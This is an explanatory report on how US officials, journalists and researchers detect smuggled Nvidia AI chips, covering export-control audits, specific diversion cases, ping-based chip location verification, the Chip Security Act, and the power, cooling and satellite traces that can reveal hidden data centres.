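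An unverified rating can be hard to interpret. In one case, a company supposedly based in Hong Kong did not respond to the request for a check and had no premises there. It might have been a front or might only have closed, and either way the officer had no goods to examine. The officer recommended adding the company to the Unverified List, but nobody nominated it. Supervisors attributed this to staff turnover.

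### How many exports get a check?

American exporters made about 9.35 million shipments to China and Hong Kong between fiscal years 2020 and 2024, and BIS approved 642 post-shipment verifications, about one for every 14,600 shipments, according to figures in the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026). The number approved each year ranged from 62 in 2022 to 238 in 2023.

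These figures cover all kinds of goods, not just chips, and many of the shipments were probably harmless. BIS also tries to check the risky ones, so a diverted shipment should have a higher than one in 14,600 chance of being checked. How much higher depends on how well the specialists identify risky shipments.

Even choosing perfectly among these exports would miss most of the chip diversions described below. A server that goes from Taiwan to Malaysia and then secretly to Shanghai never appears in American records as an export to China. BIS would have to visit the buyer in Malaysia to find out that the server was gone. Congress has approved another $44 million for BIS to combat illicit technology exports, with provisions for new export control officers in Taiwan and Finland, according to Gerut.

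The auditors found that 99 of the 642 verifications had stayed open in BIS's records for months or years. Officers had never carried out 23 of these, which covered goods worth $1.75 million. The public version of the audit leaves out what the goods were.

Officers had carried out most of the other 76, but the specialists had not rated and submitted the results in time. BIS gives specialists ten days to submit a favourable result and five days for any other. Half of the 76 had been open for more than a year. Because of the delays, specialists had not put buyers with bad results on the watch list in 13 cases, and in five they had not opened a preliminary investigation. Until a buyer is on the watch list, colleagues who review its next licence application may not know about the bad result.

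BIS managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. The bureau's case software couldn't send reminders, so supervisors had to look through the checks one at a time. BIS accepted both of the auditors' recommendations but rejected their conclusion that it had not done enough to enforce the controls, pointing out that end-use checks are only one part of its enforcement.

### How officials choose what to check

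BIS specialists chose targets for checks related to Russia and Belarus by searching millions of shipping records by hand and tracking suspicious ones in spreadsheets, according to a May 2026 audit by the Commerce Department's Office of Inspector General. A senior official compared the work to finding a needle in a haystack.

BIS has guidelines for deciding which shipments are risky, but most of the specialists the auditors interviewed didn't say they used them, and one was unfamiliar with them. One specialist searched shipments up to 12 months old, while another went back five years. None of the specialists carried out a risk assessment or recorded why they picked particular shipments, so BIS can't tell which ways of choosing have worked best.

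| Fiscal year | Checks | Favourable | Unfavourable | Unverified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 174 | 143 | 2 | 29 |
| 2023 | 502 | 401 | 36 | 65 |
| Total | 676 | 544 | 38 | 94 |

The share of unfavourable results rose from 1% to 7% between the two years. This might mean that more buyers were breaking the rules after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, or that specialists had become better at picking out suspicious ones. The first explanation would suggest that BIS was missing more diversions and the second that it was missing fewer, but we can't tell from the figures how much each contributed.

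The share of checks that found violations was about 6% if all 94 buyers with unverified results were honest, and about 20% if none were. Neither figure is a diversion rate for trade as a whole, because specialists picked these shipments for looking risky and an unfavourable rating can reflect violations other than diversion.

The ratings were also poorly supported. The auditors found that 111 of the 157 checks they reviewed lacked shipping records or other supporting evidence in the central system. Specialists later produced more documents for 79 of them, but couldn't find any for seven checks, not even the officer's account of the visit.

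The delay continues after a check, because investigating and closing a case generally takes four to five years. BIS opened 290 cases related to Russia or Belarus in the audit period and had closed only seven.

### How journalists found the Shanghai rack

Shanghai Shuoyao, the company that listed the Shanghai rack as collateral, borrowed 96 million yuan (about $14 million) from Shanghai Innovation Bank, The Straits Times reported. The filing presumably included the serial number because a lender needs to know exactly which machine it is accepting as collateral.

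After Bloomberg's report, Gigabyte traced the rack to a Malaysian customer. Gigabyte said it had shipped the machine as a sample unit, obtained all the required export permits and signed an agreement that barred resale to restricted destinations, according to The Rakyat Post. It asked the customer for an explanation and said it would stop supplying them if they had broken the agreement.

At that point neither US officials nor Taiwanese prosecutors had contacted Gigabyte, according to The Straits Times. The journalists had found the first link using a public database that was also available to officials.

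The lag was at most a year, and most of it came before the filing in November 2026, since the journalists published their findings within weeks of it. The rack might have stayed unnoticed for much longer if Shuoyao had not borrowed against it or had left out the serial number.

Much of the route remains unknown. Gigabyte has not named the customer, and the public doesn't know whether that company sold the rack, lent it or was deceived. Nobody has published a customs declaration for the rack or said when it entered China. It is also unclear whether the smaller shipments Gigabyte later made to the same customer are still in Malaysia. Malaysia's government has acknowledged that the country has no specific law against physically re-exporting chips, so customs officers there may have had no reason to stop the rack even if they had seen it leave.

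Loan records may reveal more equipment. Reuters found records at China's central bank showing that companies linked to Alice Huang had used up to $270 million in AI computing equipment to raise money. Huang, who is not related to Jensen Huang, has ties to companies that invested in the Shanghai data centre. One borrower, Shanghai Longjie, listed Supermicro and Dell servers containing older restricted chips. It is unclear whether the US had approved those shipments, so a server's appearance in the records does not prove that it was diverted.

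These records cover only equipment that someone has borrowed against. They may also become less useful, because Chinese borrowers now know that journalists read them and have good reason to leave out serial numbers.

### How much of Megaspeed's hardware is where it should be?

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, in 2023. Nvidia approved the company within four days, and Megaspeed became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. It imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware up to 2025, according to press reports cited by C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that uses public records to investigate illicit networks.

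Investigators want to know whether all of that hardware is still where Megaspeed was allowed to use it. In principle, they could subtract resales from receipts and compare the result with the number of servers in its data centres. At $264,108 a server, the price on the customs declaration for the "storage chassis" sent to Shanghai Kezhan, $4.6 billion would buy about 17,400 servers. The real number could be very different, because prices vary and the total may include other hardware. To check, an investigator would need a list of serial numbers and access to every site.

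Only the import side of this balance is public. Without a published count of the servers, outsiders can't tell whether any are missing. Commerce opened an investigation in 2024 after its own monitoring turned up suspicious activity, and in May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. In June 2025, BIS agents and Singaporean officials carried out an end-use check at Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive. The two US departments gave this timeline in a joint statement that doesn't identify the items involved or announce any charges, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

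Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed the same month. Jensen Huang told senators that Nvidia's general counsel made the decision after some shipment inspections were blocked. He said Nvidia had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips but was still investigating. His account needs corroboration because he has acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang and, according to The Korea Times, his general counsel had given contradictory testimony the day before.

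A customer that one supplier cuts off may still be able to buy from others. Shipping records that Reuters reviewed show that Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary imported Nvidia hardware between 2024 and 2026 from suppliers including a Gigabyte unit. If any of those shipments came after June 2025, other companies were still supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia had stopped.

Megaspeed denies wrongdoing and says that Alice Huang left the company in August 2025. Bloomberg reported that it had no evidence that Megaspeed itself diverted hardware to the Shanghai site. However, in 2024 Megaspeed showed investors an image of the Shanghai project when describing its largest data centre, without naming the country where that data centre was located.

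In November 2026 Commerce put Megaspeed and six other companies on the Entity List, a list of foreign companies that need a licence to receive American goods. Commerce cited a "significant risk" that they were or would become involved in diversion but didn't state in the rule that diversion had occurred, according to Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026), a blog post that quotes the rule. The listing is therefore evidence of official suspicion but doesn't show that chips went missing. It came about 17 months after the end-use check. Senator Maria Cantwell had already accused Commerce of delaying restrictions on Megaspeed despite repeated warnings, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

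### Front companies and messages

In March 2026 federal prosecutors announced the arrest of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the American server maker Supermicro. They allege that he masterminded a $2.5 billion scheme to send the company's servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. According to Gerut, prosecutors did not name Supermicro or any of its other executives in the case. Gerut doesn't report what first alerted the investigators.

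If the allegation is true, the case shows the limits of a seller's own checks. The sales records would have listed the servers as sold to a customer in a permitted country, and a senior employee at the seller would have known this was misleading. An auditor who read only the invoices would have found nothing wrong.

A seller's checks seem to have worked better against another alleged scheme. Prosecutors say Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English invented buyers in Thailand to obtain Nvidia servers for China. In October 2023 English allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million, including 600 with chips that needed a licence for export to China. One company's compliance controls stopped the purchase, and an order for another 500 servers also failed.

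The strongest evidence against the three men seems to be their messages to each other. In March 2024 Kelly allegedly drafted a pitch that mentioned Chinese buyers, and 28 minutes later Zheng told him to remove every reference to China. Court records contain screenshots of the exchange. Messages like these can show that someone intended to divert the servers, which is hard to prove from false papers alone because the seller may have been careless. But investigators need a suspect before they can search a phone, so messages are usually more useful for proving a diversion than for detecting one.

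Prosecutors in Florida allege that Hon Ning "Matthew" Ho and Cham "Tony" Li used a fake property company in Tampa to send Nvidia chips to China through Thailand and Malaysia. The prosecutors told the court that 400 A100 chips went to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement disrupted two other alleged attempts, one involving ten supercomputers with H100 chips and the other 50 H200 chips.

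By November 2026 prosecutors had charged 17 people in six chip-smuggling investigations, according to Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'*.

### Shipments that C4ADS found in trade records

C4ADS used trade data to identify 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China between 2023 and 2025. Together the shipments were worth about $13.4 million, or $268,000 each on average.

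C4ADS counted only chips that the records mentioned explicitly, so it could find only shipments that were declared fairly honestly. Its search would miss servers declared as storage equipment. The single Kezhan shipment declared as "storage chassis" was worth $11 million, almost as much as all 50 shipments C4ADS found. The $13.4 million is therefore a minimum, as C4ADS itself says, and can't be used to estimate the total.

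C4ADS also searched Chinese government procurement records from July 2025 to January 2026 and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted chips for about $1.7 million. The chips were often part of large orders for many products, and many of the sellers had no established licence to sell Nvidia equipment. One buyer, a state institute called the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, ordered four A100 chips, according to C4ADS's *Chinese Procurement of Restricted AI Chips*.

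A purchase contract is strong evidence that a buyer in China expected to receive a restricted chip, but weaker evidence of when the chip entered the country. The United States has restricted the A100 only since October 2022, so a reseller could still have stock it imported lawfully before then. In 2024, Reuters reported that Chinese buyers had obtained restricted chips through local resellers, but it couldn't establish whether the resellers had acquired them before the rules tightened. A serial number could settle the question, because the maker would know when it shipped the machine.

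### What exposed each case

| Case | What brought it to light | Lag | What remains unproven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai rack | Serial number in a loan filing, found by journalists | Up to a year | Who moved it, and how |
| Kezhan "storage chassis" | Mismatched customs declaration, reported by journalists | About 18 months | What was in the shipment |
| Megaspeed | Commerce's monitoring | Unknown | Whether it diverted anything |
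| Orders for Thailand | Seller's compliance controls, then messages | 29 months from the first order to charges | The allegations; both orders failed |
| Supermicro co-founder | Not reported | Unknown | The allegations |
| C4ADS's 50 shipments | Trade data, found by researchers | At least eight months | Whether anyone broke the law knowingly |

In three of the six cases, outsiders discovered the diversion by reading records created for another purpose, such as securing a loan or clearing customs. The lags for those cases are measured to the date of publication, so officials may have known earlier. Stock counts and informants do not appear as the first clue in any published account of the six cases, though investigators have good reasons to keep informants secret.

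The table leaves out diversions that used consistent false papers and a cash purchase, because journalists and trade-data analysts would have nothing to notice. Known cases therefore probably make documents look more effective at exposing diversion than they are.

### New rules and the Senate hearing

Tom's Guide's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang grilled by Congress over AI chip smuggling* reports that Nvidia has developed software meant to help detect diverted chips and is creating two senior posts for compliance and intelligence. Huang told senators at a hearing in December 2026, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it", according to Mollman and Feldman's *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Nvidia had insisted for years that its products had no black market, and Huang maintained that the company had complied with the export controls.

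Since 19 November, American rules have required a licence to ship advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. Companies based in the United States are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause AI server shipments to all of these countries except Brazil.

The licence requirement should help detect diversion as well as prevent it. An exporter must name the buyer in its application, so BIS can do a pre-license check and will later have a list of machines to look for. The rules also cover chips for data centres that will supply computing power to companies based in China, which can't be detected by counting servers.

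A licence application is still only as reliable as the buyer it names. Prosecutors allege that English and his partners had already faked end-user certificates for their Thai buyers. Servers that reached Malaysia before the rules took effect may never have been covered by an American licence application, so to find them officials will have to start with the sales records of companies like Gigabyte.

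## Can AI chips be made to reveal their location?

An officer who visits a Malaysian data centre can count the servers there that day but cannot tell where they will be a week later. Some researchers and members of Congress want a cheaper check that officials or chipmakers could repeat as often as they liked. In delay-based, or ping-based, location verification, a chip would respond to a message sent over the internet, and the response time would set a maximum distance between the chip and the sender.

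### How a reply time limits distance

The check starts when a landmark server, a trusted computer at a known place, sends the chip an unpredictable random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The server uses the matching public key to confirm that the reply came from that chip, and records how long the exchange took.

Because no signal can travel faster than light, the reply time sets an upper limit on the distance:

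d ≤ v × t ÷ 2

where d is the distance to the chip, t is the time for the round trip and v is the signal's speed. Light in optical fibre covers about 200,000 km a second. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is at most 1,000 km away. A cautious checker might use the speed of light in a vacuum instead, because radio links are faster than fibre. That would raise the limit to 1,500 km.

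Suppose a server in Kuala Lumpur checks a chip that should be in Malaysia. Shanghai is about 3,750 km away, so a reply from there through fibre would take at least about 37 milliseconds. A reply in 10 milliseconds therefore rules out Shanghai. A reply in 60 milliseconds rules out very little, because the chip could be in Shanghai or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow network. The check can show that a chip is near its authorised site, but a slow reply can't prove that it is in China.

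Cables rarely run straight and the chip needs time to sign the number, so replies take longer, and each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the distance limit. Congestion can also slow a reply but never speed it up, so the checker can reduce the error by repeating the test and keeping the shortest time.

A smuggler could route the message through a computer in Malaysia, but that computer couldn't sign the reply, and passing the message on to the real chip would take longer. Delaying replies on purpose enlarges the area where the chip could be instead of moving it, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* points out. An unusually large area would be a reason to investigate.

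*Location Verification for AI Chips*, by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), considers the method precise enough for export controls, though much less precise than satellite positioning. Whether it is precise enough depends on where the chip is. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply from the chip within about 1.3 milliseconds to rule out China. In Malaysia the limit can be far looser.

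### The key, the servers and the connection

The check works only if the chip's key stays secret. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip could extract its key. Another computer could then answer in the chip's place, and the reply time would indicate that computer's distance instead. Tee and Happel propose identifying chips by a fingerprint of the hardware rather than a stored key. Their method recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but only in small-scale tests. Even an error rate of 0.1% would misidentify 100 chips in a fleet of 100,000.

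Location verification also requires trusted servers near the places where chips are supposed to be. IAPS estimated that this would take 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 a year each, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The total would be $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. But IAPS also says a software solution would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, possibly because that figure leaves out new servers. They might not be necessary, since a demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers from Google's ordinary cloud service. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 47 servers at the price on Kezhan's customs form.

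Finally, the chip must be running and online. Avellar (2026) notes in another IAPS report, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, that the method reveals little while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. This is a serious gap because smugglers often divert chips before anyone installs them, so a chip that goes to China from a Malaysian warehouse may never have responded to a location check.

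### Satellites, shipment trackers and inspections

Satellite positioning seems a poor alternative. Transformer reports that its signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake.

A tracker hidden in a shipment can show where chips go in transit. US authorities have secretly put trackers in some shipments of advanced chips that they thought might be diverted to China, according to a Reuters report cited by Fortune (2025). Law enforcement agencies have used such devices for decades, though seldom for chips. Because officials have to suspect a shipment before they can put a tracker in it, trackers are better for following suspected smugglers than for finding unknown ones. They also stop revealing where the chips are once someone unpacks the shipment and throws the tracker away.

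Internet addresses are weaker evidence. In October 2026 a security company called Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 chips, a restricted model, through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the public. The chips' addresses appeared to be in China, but Lava acknowledged that traffic from hardware elsewhere could pass through a Chinese address, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026).

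In their 2026 report *Tracking AI Chips*, Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared geolocation, including satellite positioning and delay-based checks, with inventory software and with inspections in person, by video and by mail. They assessed whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Feldgoise described the results in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, an interview with Tavenner (2026). Only in-person inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria.

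The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare how many diverted chips these two methods would detect per dollar. Delay-based checks did at least as well as inspections in every scenario. This result comes from a model rather than a field trial, and Feldgoise said that delay-based checks still had serious limitations.

CSET rejected video inspections as not secure enough, but Avellar is more willing to use them. An auditor would direct someone walking through the data centre with a camera. This costs less than a visit, but the customer could stage the scene or use AI to fake the footage. Both recommend combining delay-based checks with visits, and Avellar suggests using the checks to decide which sites to inspect. BIS could then send its few officers to sites that looked suspicious.

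### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software, called Fleet Intelligence, that can estimate where its chips are. It introduced the software in December 2025, mainly to help data centres monitor their hardware, and made it generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a program on its servers that sends data such as temperature and power use to an Nvidia cloud service, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reported before the software's release that it estimates location from communication delays with Nvidia's servers.

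TecnoAndroid reports that the software runs on three chip generations, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but that only the newer two have the cryptographic check that confirms a chip is genuine. The H100 is a Hopper chip. The older A100, which Chinese institutions have bought, is from none of them.

By early November 2026 Nvidia was requiring cloud companies in Southeast Asia to join the system if they wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November it announced that some AI-focused cloud providers outside the United States would have to use the software, so that they could show Commerce Department auditors which chips they had and where. Nvidia also said it would check customers' sites after delivery. The software covered more than 100,000 data centre chips by then, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands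 chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*.

That number is small compared with one company's imports. Malaysian trade records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 processors in one month of 2025, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026).

The main criticism is that Fleet Intelligence can't find smuggled chips by itself. Korea JoongAng Daily's *Nvidia tightens chip tracking ahead of Huang's congressional appearance* reports that TechCrunch made this point on the day of the announcement and added that the software doesn't provide data directly to Nvidia. The data goes to a service that Nvidia runs, so accounts differ on how much the company can see. Tom's Hardware says only that Nvidia doesn't automatically receive location data from every customer.

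The criticism holds no matter how much Nvidia can see. A buyer in Shanghai with smuggled servers has no reason to install the software, and a Malaysian company that secretly resells half its chips could install it only on the other half. Auditors would notice only if they knew how many chips the company had received. Nvidia hasn't said what will happen to customers that don't comply, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

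### What it means when a chip stops answering

A chip that doesn't respond to a location check may be in China, awaiting repair, or in a data centre with no internet connection. A missing response suggests diversion only if the chip is registered and its owner must keep it responding. Otherwise, a diverted chip looks the same as one whose owner never signed up.

IAPS therefore suggests combining delay-based checks with a central chip registry. Each entry could link a chip's key and serial number to its buyer and approved site. It would also need a deadline for the chip's first response, because otherwise a chip diverted on the way to the data centre would never be overdue. The registry would have to record any lawful resale too.

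A hypothetical example shows how a chip's failure to respond could help inspectors find diverted chips. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips, and smugglers have diverted 200 of them, which no longer respond. In any month, 2% of the other chips also fail to respond for innocent reasons such as repairs. That makes 2,196 unresponsive chips, of which about 9% are diverted. An inspector who looked for a random unresponsive chip would be about 45 times as likely to find a diversion as one who picked from the whole register, but would still usually find an innocent explanation.

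The number of chips that stop responding at once would help narrow the search further. Broken chips are likely to stop a few at a time, while all 72 chips in a diverted rack would stop together. A power cut or a move to another building could have the same effect, so officials would still have to ask the owner or visit the site.

The registry could also shorten the detection lag. If chips had to respond every month, a diverted chip that was switched off would be overdue within a month, compared with a lag of up to a year for the Shanghai rack. But a registry started now would be much less useful for chips already abroad, unless their owners agreed to register them.

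### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make some form of location check a condition of exporting advanced chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and eight members of the House introduced their own version on 15 May, according to Reuters (2025). The original bill gave 180 days for the requirement to take effect, but the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year.

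That version allows the security mechanism to be software, hardware or a physical measure, including "periodic on-site audits or inventories", so it doesn't require the chips themselves to report their location. The Commerce Department would decide what to require. Sworn statements from companies could also count, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026), but they would be a weak choice, since smugglers have allegedly faked end-user certificates. Chipmakers would also have to notify the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*.

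In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) objects that "periodic" audits needn't be random, so a company could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the point is sound. BIS's existing checks have the same weakness when buyers get advance notice.

In early December 2026 Senator Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed to add the Act to the annual defence package, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act now has a good chance of becoming law. When Scott agreed, it was not yet law and the final package had not been published.

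The chip industry has mainly questioned whether location verification is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements untested and potentially unworkable. Nvidia had told congressional staff in 2025 that locating its chips would take entirely new technology and that the method would be easy to fool, according to former staffers cited by Freedom Bunker.

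Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois and co-sponsor of the bill, says Nvidia took a different position in private. He told MIT Technology Review that when he discussed the measures with Nvidia's representatives, they said that of course the company could do it. They never put this in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests for comment, Infobae reports. Foster's account is uncorroborated, and he has an interest in the bill's success. But Nvidia's release of Fleet Intelligence makes it hard to believe that locating chips needed entirely new technology. It is still uncertain how well the method would work if owners tampered with their chips instead of cooperating.

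Opponents also worry that foreign buyers might turn to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei if they thought American chips were spying on them. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned Nvidia about possible backdoors. Supporters reply that a delay-based check needn't reveal any of the data a chip is processing. *The Chip Security Act*, by the CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, also says the bill forbids kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely, but the passage it quotes says only that the bill doesn't require them.

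In *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage*, Hoefer (2025), a government relations strategist, argues that location-tracking rules would burden honest companies while smugglers found ways around them. Hoefer also notes that a chip's location doesn't show who is using it. Like server counts, location checks can't reveal that a chip has been rented out to a Chinese company. The argument about burden is less convincing, because each honest company whose chips respond to location checks leaves inspectors fewer places to search.

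Foster plans to propose a stricter law next year. Operators would need a licence to run advanced chips, and each chip would have to verify its licence before it connected. Officials could still lose track of a diverted chip, but the chip would be less useful to whoever had it.

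## Can a data centre full of diverted chips be hidden?

The owner of a smuggled chip can keep it out of every register, but still has to power and cool it. That is easy for one server, but thousands of chips need so much electricity and cooling that outsiders may notice the building. Investigators would still have to show that the chips inside were diverted.

### The traces of a large cluster

| Trace | Who or what can pick it up | What weakens it |
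|---|---|---|
| Electricity demand | The utility's meters and bills | Generating power on site |
| Cooling equipment and heat | Satellite photographs, thermal cameras | Indoor equipment, a site underground |
| Construction | Repeated satellite images, building permits | Using an existing building |
| Grid connection | Images of substations, grid operators' announcements | A substation with a roof |
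| Fibre and network traffic | Telecoms records, signals intelligence | Disconnecting the cluster from outside networks |
| Purchases | Customs, sales, loan and tender records | False papers, front companies |
| Staff | Whistleblowers, interviews, informants | A small and loyal workforce |

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so a site that draws a lot of power also needs a lot of cooling. An owner who generates power on site stays out of the utility's records but still needs the cooling equipment. Gas turbines also have exhaust stacks that analysts can see from above.

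Network traffic is a fairly weak sign of a hidden data centre, because chips that train a model together constantly exchange results over cables inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the traffic leaving the site is modest and intermittent, and that the owner can cut it off altogether.

### From one megawatt to a hundred

Analysts usually measure clusters in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing capacity. Koopmanschap and Barten use Nvidia's specifications to estimate that 10,000 H100-equivalents need about 10 megawatts (MW), or 1 kilowatt each. Figures from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing, imply 0.8 to 1.3 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at the largest American sites.

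These figures cover only the computing equipment. Epoch assumes that cooling and other losses raise peak demand for the whole site to 1.4 times as much, or 1.2 times for the biggest cloud companies. The table uses 1 kilowatt and the 1.4 multiplier.

| H100-equivalents | Computing equipment | Whole site | Comparable demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 1.4 MW | A large hospital or a cold-storage warehouse |
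| 10,000 | 10 MW | 14 MW | A paper mill, a chemical plant or a large university campus |
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 140 MW | Nearly three cities the size of Albany, New York |

A site begins to stand out from ordinary industry at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, mainly because of its cooling. At that size, operators tend to use cooling towers or large water-cooled plants, which are economic only above 5 to 10 MW. The chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so a row of towers beside a building that small looks odd.

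An operator with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers, long boxes with fans that also sit on hospitals, supermarkets and offices. A cluster of 100 fits in a 12-metre container cooled by the kind of air conditioning found on 43% of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten also cite a test of Joshua Clymer's software for recognising data centres in satellite images. The software recognised every data centre above 10 MW in the sample and missed all four below that size. This supports the threshold, but four is a very small sample. The test also doesn't show how many false alarms the software would raise in a nationwide search.

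Electricity records can narrow the search, because most businesses use less power at night while a data centre's demand hardly changes. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. The United States has 137 known cryptocurrency mining sites with an average capacity of 75 MW, so a steady demand of 14 MW would not by itself identify an AI data centre.

### How Epoch AI finds and measures data centres

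Epoch AI maintains the most detailed public list of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, its researchers learn of sites from company announcements, news reports, social media or other databases. If they know only the county, they search satellite images for freshly cleared land and buildings that resemble the owner's others. They found Amazon's data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, this way after reading that the company was building there.

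Rows of cooling units with fans, lines of backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory. In America, diesel generators need an air-quality permit because they pollute, and the permit lists the number of generators and the power of each.

To estimate the power of the computing equipment, the researchers count the cooling units and use the size and number of their fans to work out how much heat each can remove:

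IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

IT power is the power the computing equipment draws, and the overhead allows for heat from other sources, such as lighting. For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, a count of seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, gave an estimated cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit gave about 212 MW.

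Few estimates can be checked so directly. Where Epoch could compare its model's estimate of a site's power with another estimate, the model's figure was between 77% and 118% of the other. But the researchers had tuned the model partly on the same data, so it may do worse on new sites. Epoch expects 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If it estimates 100 MW, the true figure would usually be between 71 and 140 MW.

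Mistaking the type of equipment can cause much larger errors. Epoch's researchers once mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres have no obvious fans outside, yet one can hold tens of thousands of chips.

In late November 2026, Epoch's list had 96 sites with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, drew the most power, at 1,037 MW. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, Tennessee, had the most computing capacity, about 1.1 million H100-equivalents using 946 MW.

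Epoch estimates that its list covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% confidence interval of 30% to 79%. Its researchers mostly learn of data centres from public announcements and reports, so this figure doesn't measure the chance that Epoch would find a hidden site. Most of the missing 54% is probably at sites that nobody tried to hide, including many under 100 MW.

American developers often hide who is behind a project. Meta, for example, has used a holding company called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Cleanview still identified more than 500 planned sites, so disguising the owner does little to hide the building, at least in a country where anyone can read the permits.

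Analysts can also tell whether a site is running. At a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, Epoch AI looked for the coloured smears that moving fans leave in satellite images, water vapour above the cooling towers, and parked cars (*Huawei Horinger*, 2026). Thermal cameras measure heat more directly. SynMax, which sells such surveys, flew a drone over a 50 MW unit with a reported start date of October 2025 and found its roof cold, although the cooling equipment was installed.

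### Could a state hide a cluster from other states?

Most published work on hidden data centres is about a government trying to cheat on a future treaty that limits AI development. Such a government could control the permits, the utility and the airspace, so inspectors would have fewer sources than Epoch has in the United States.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls infrared imaging particularly promising for finding concealed data centres, because chips give off so much heat. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers thermal imaging feasible, but warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others and might confuse data centres with other industrial buildings.

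*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) suggests that intelligence services could probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten give the same limit for sites that nobody has tried to conceal. If a government tried to hide a site, they think outsiders couldn't rule out one of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though concealing one at the top of that range would be difficult.

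The agreement on 10,000 is weaker evidence than it looks. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on a single study using public information, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Nobody outside those agencies knows how well they combine satellite images with informants and intercepted messages.

The proposed treaty would require monitoring of clusters larger than 16 H100s. That threshold is about 600 times smaller than the sites the treaty's drafters think intelligence services could probably find. If they are right, inspectors could not enforce the rule by searching for buildings, and would need to know where the chips went when they left the factory.

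Counting chips gives an upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. By Epoch's count, manufacturers have produced 20.2 million leading AI chips, and it has traced 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think many of the other 4.5 million could also be traced, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. But that limit is very high, since a million chips could fill one of the largest data centres in the world.

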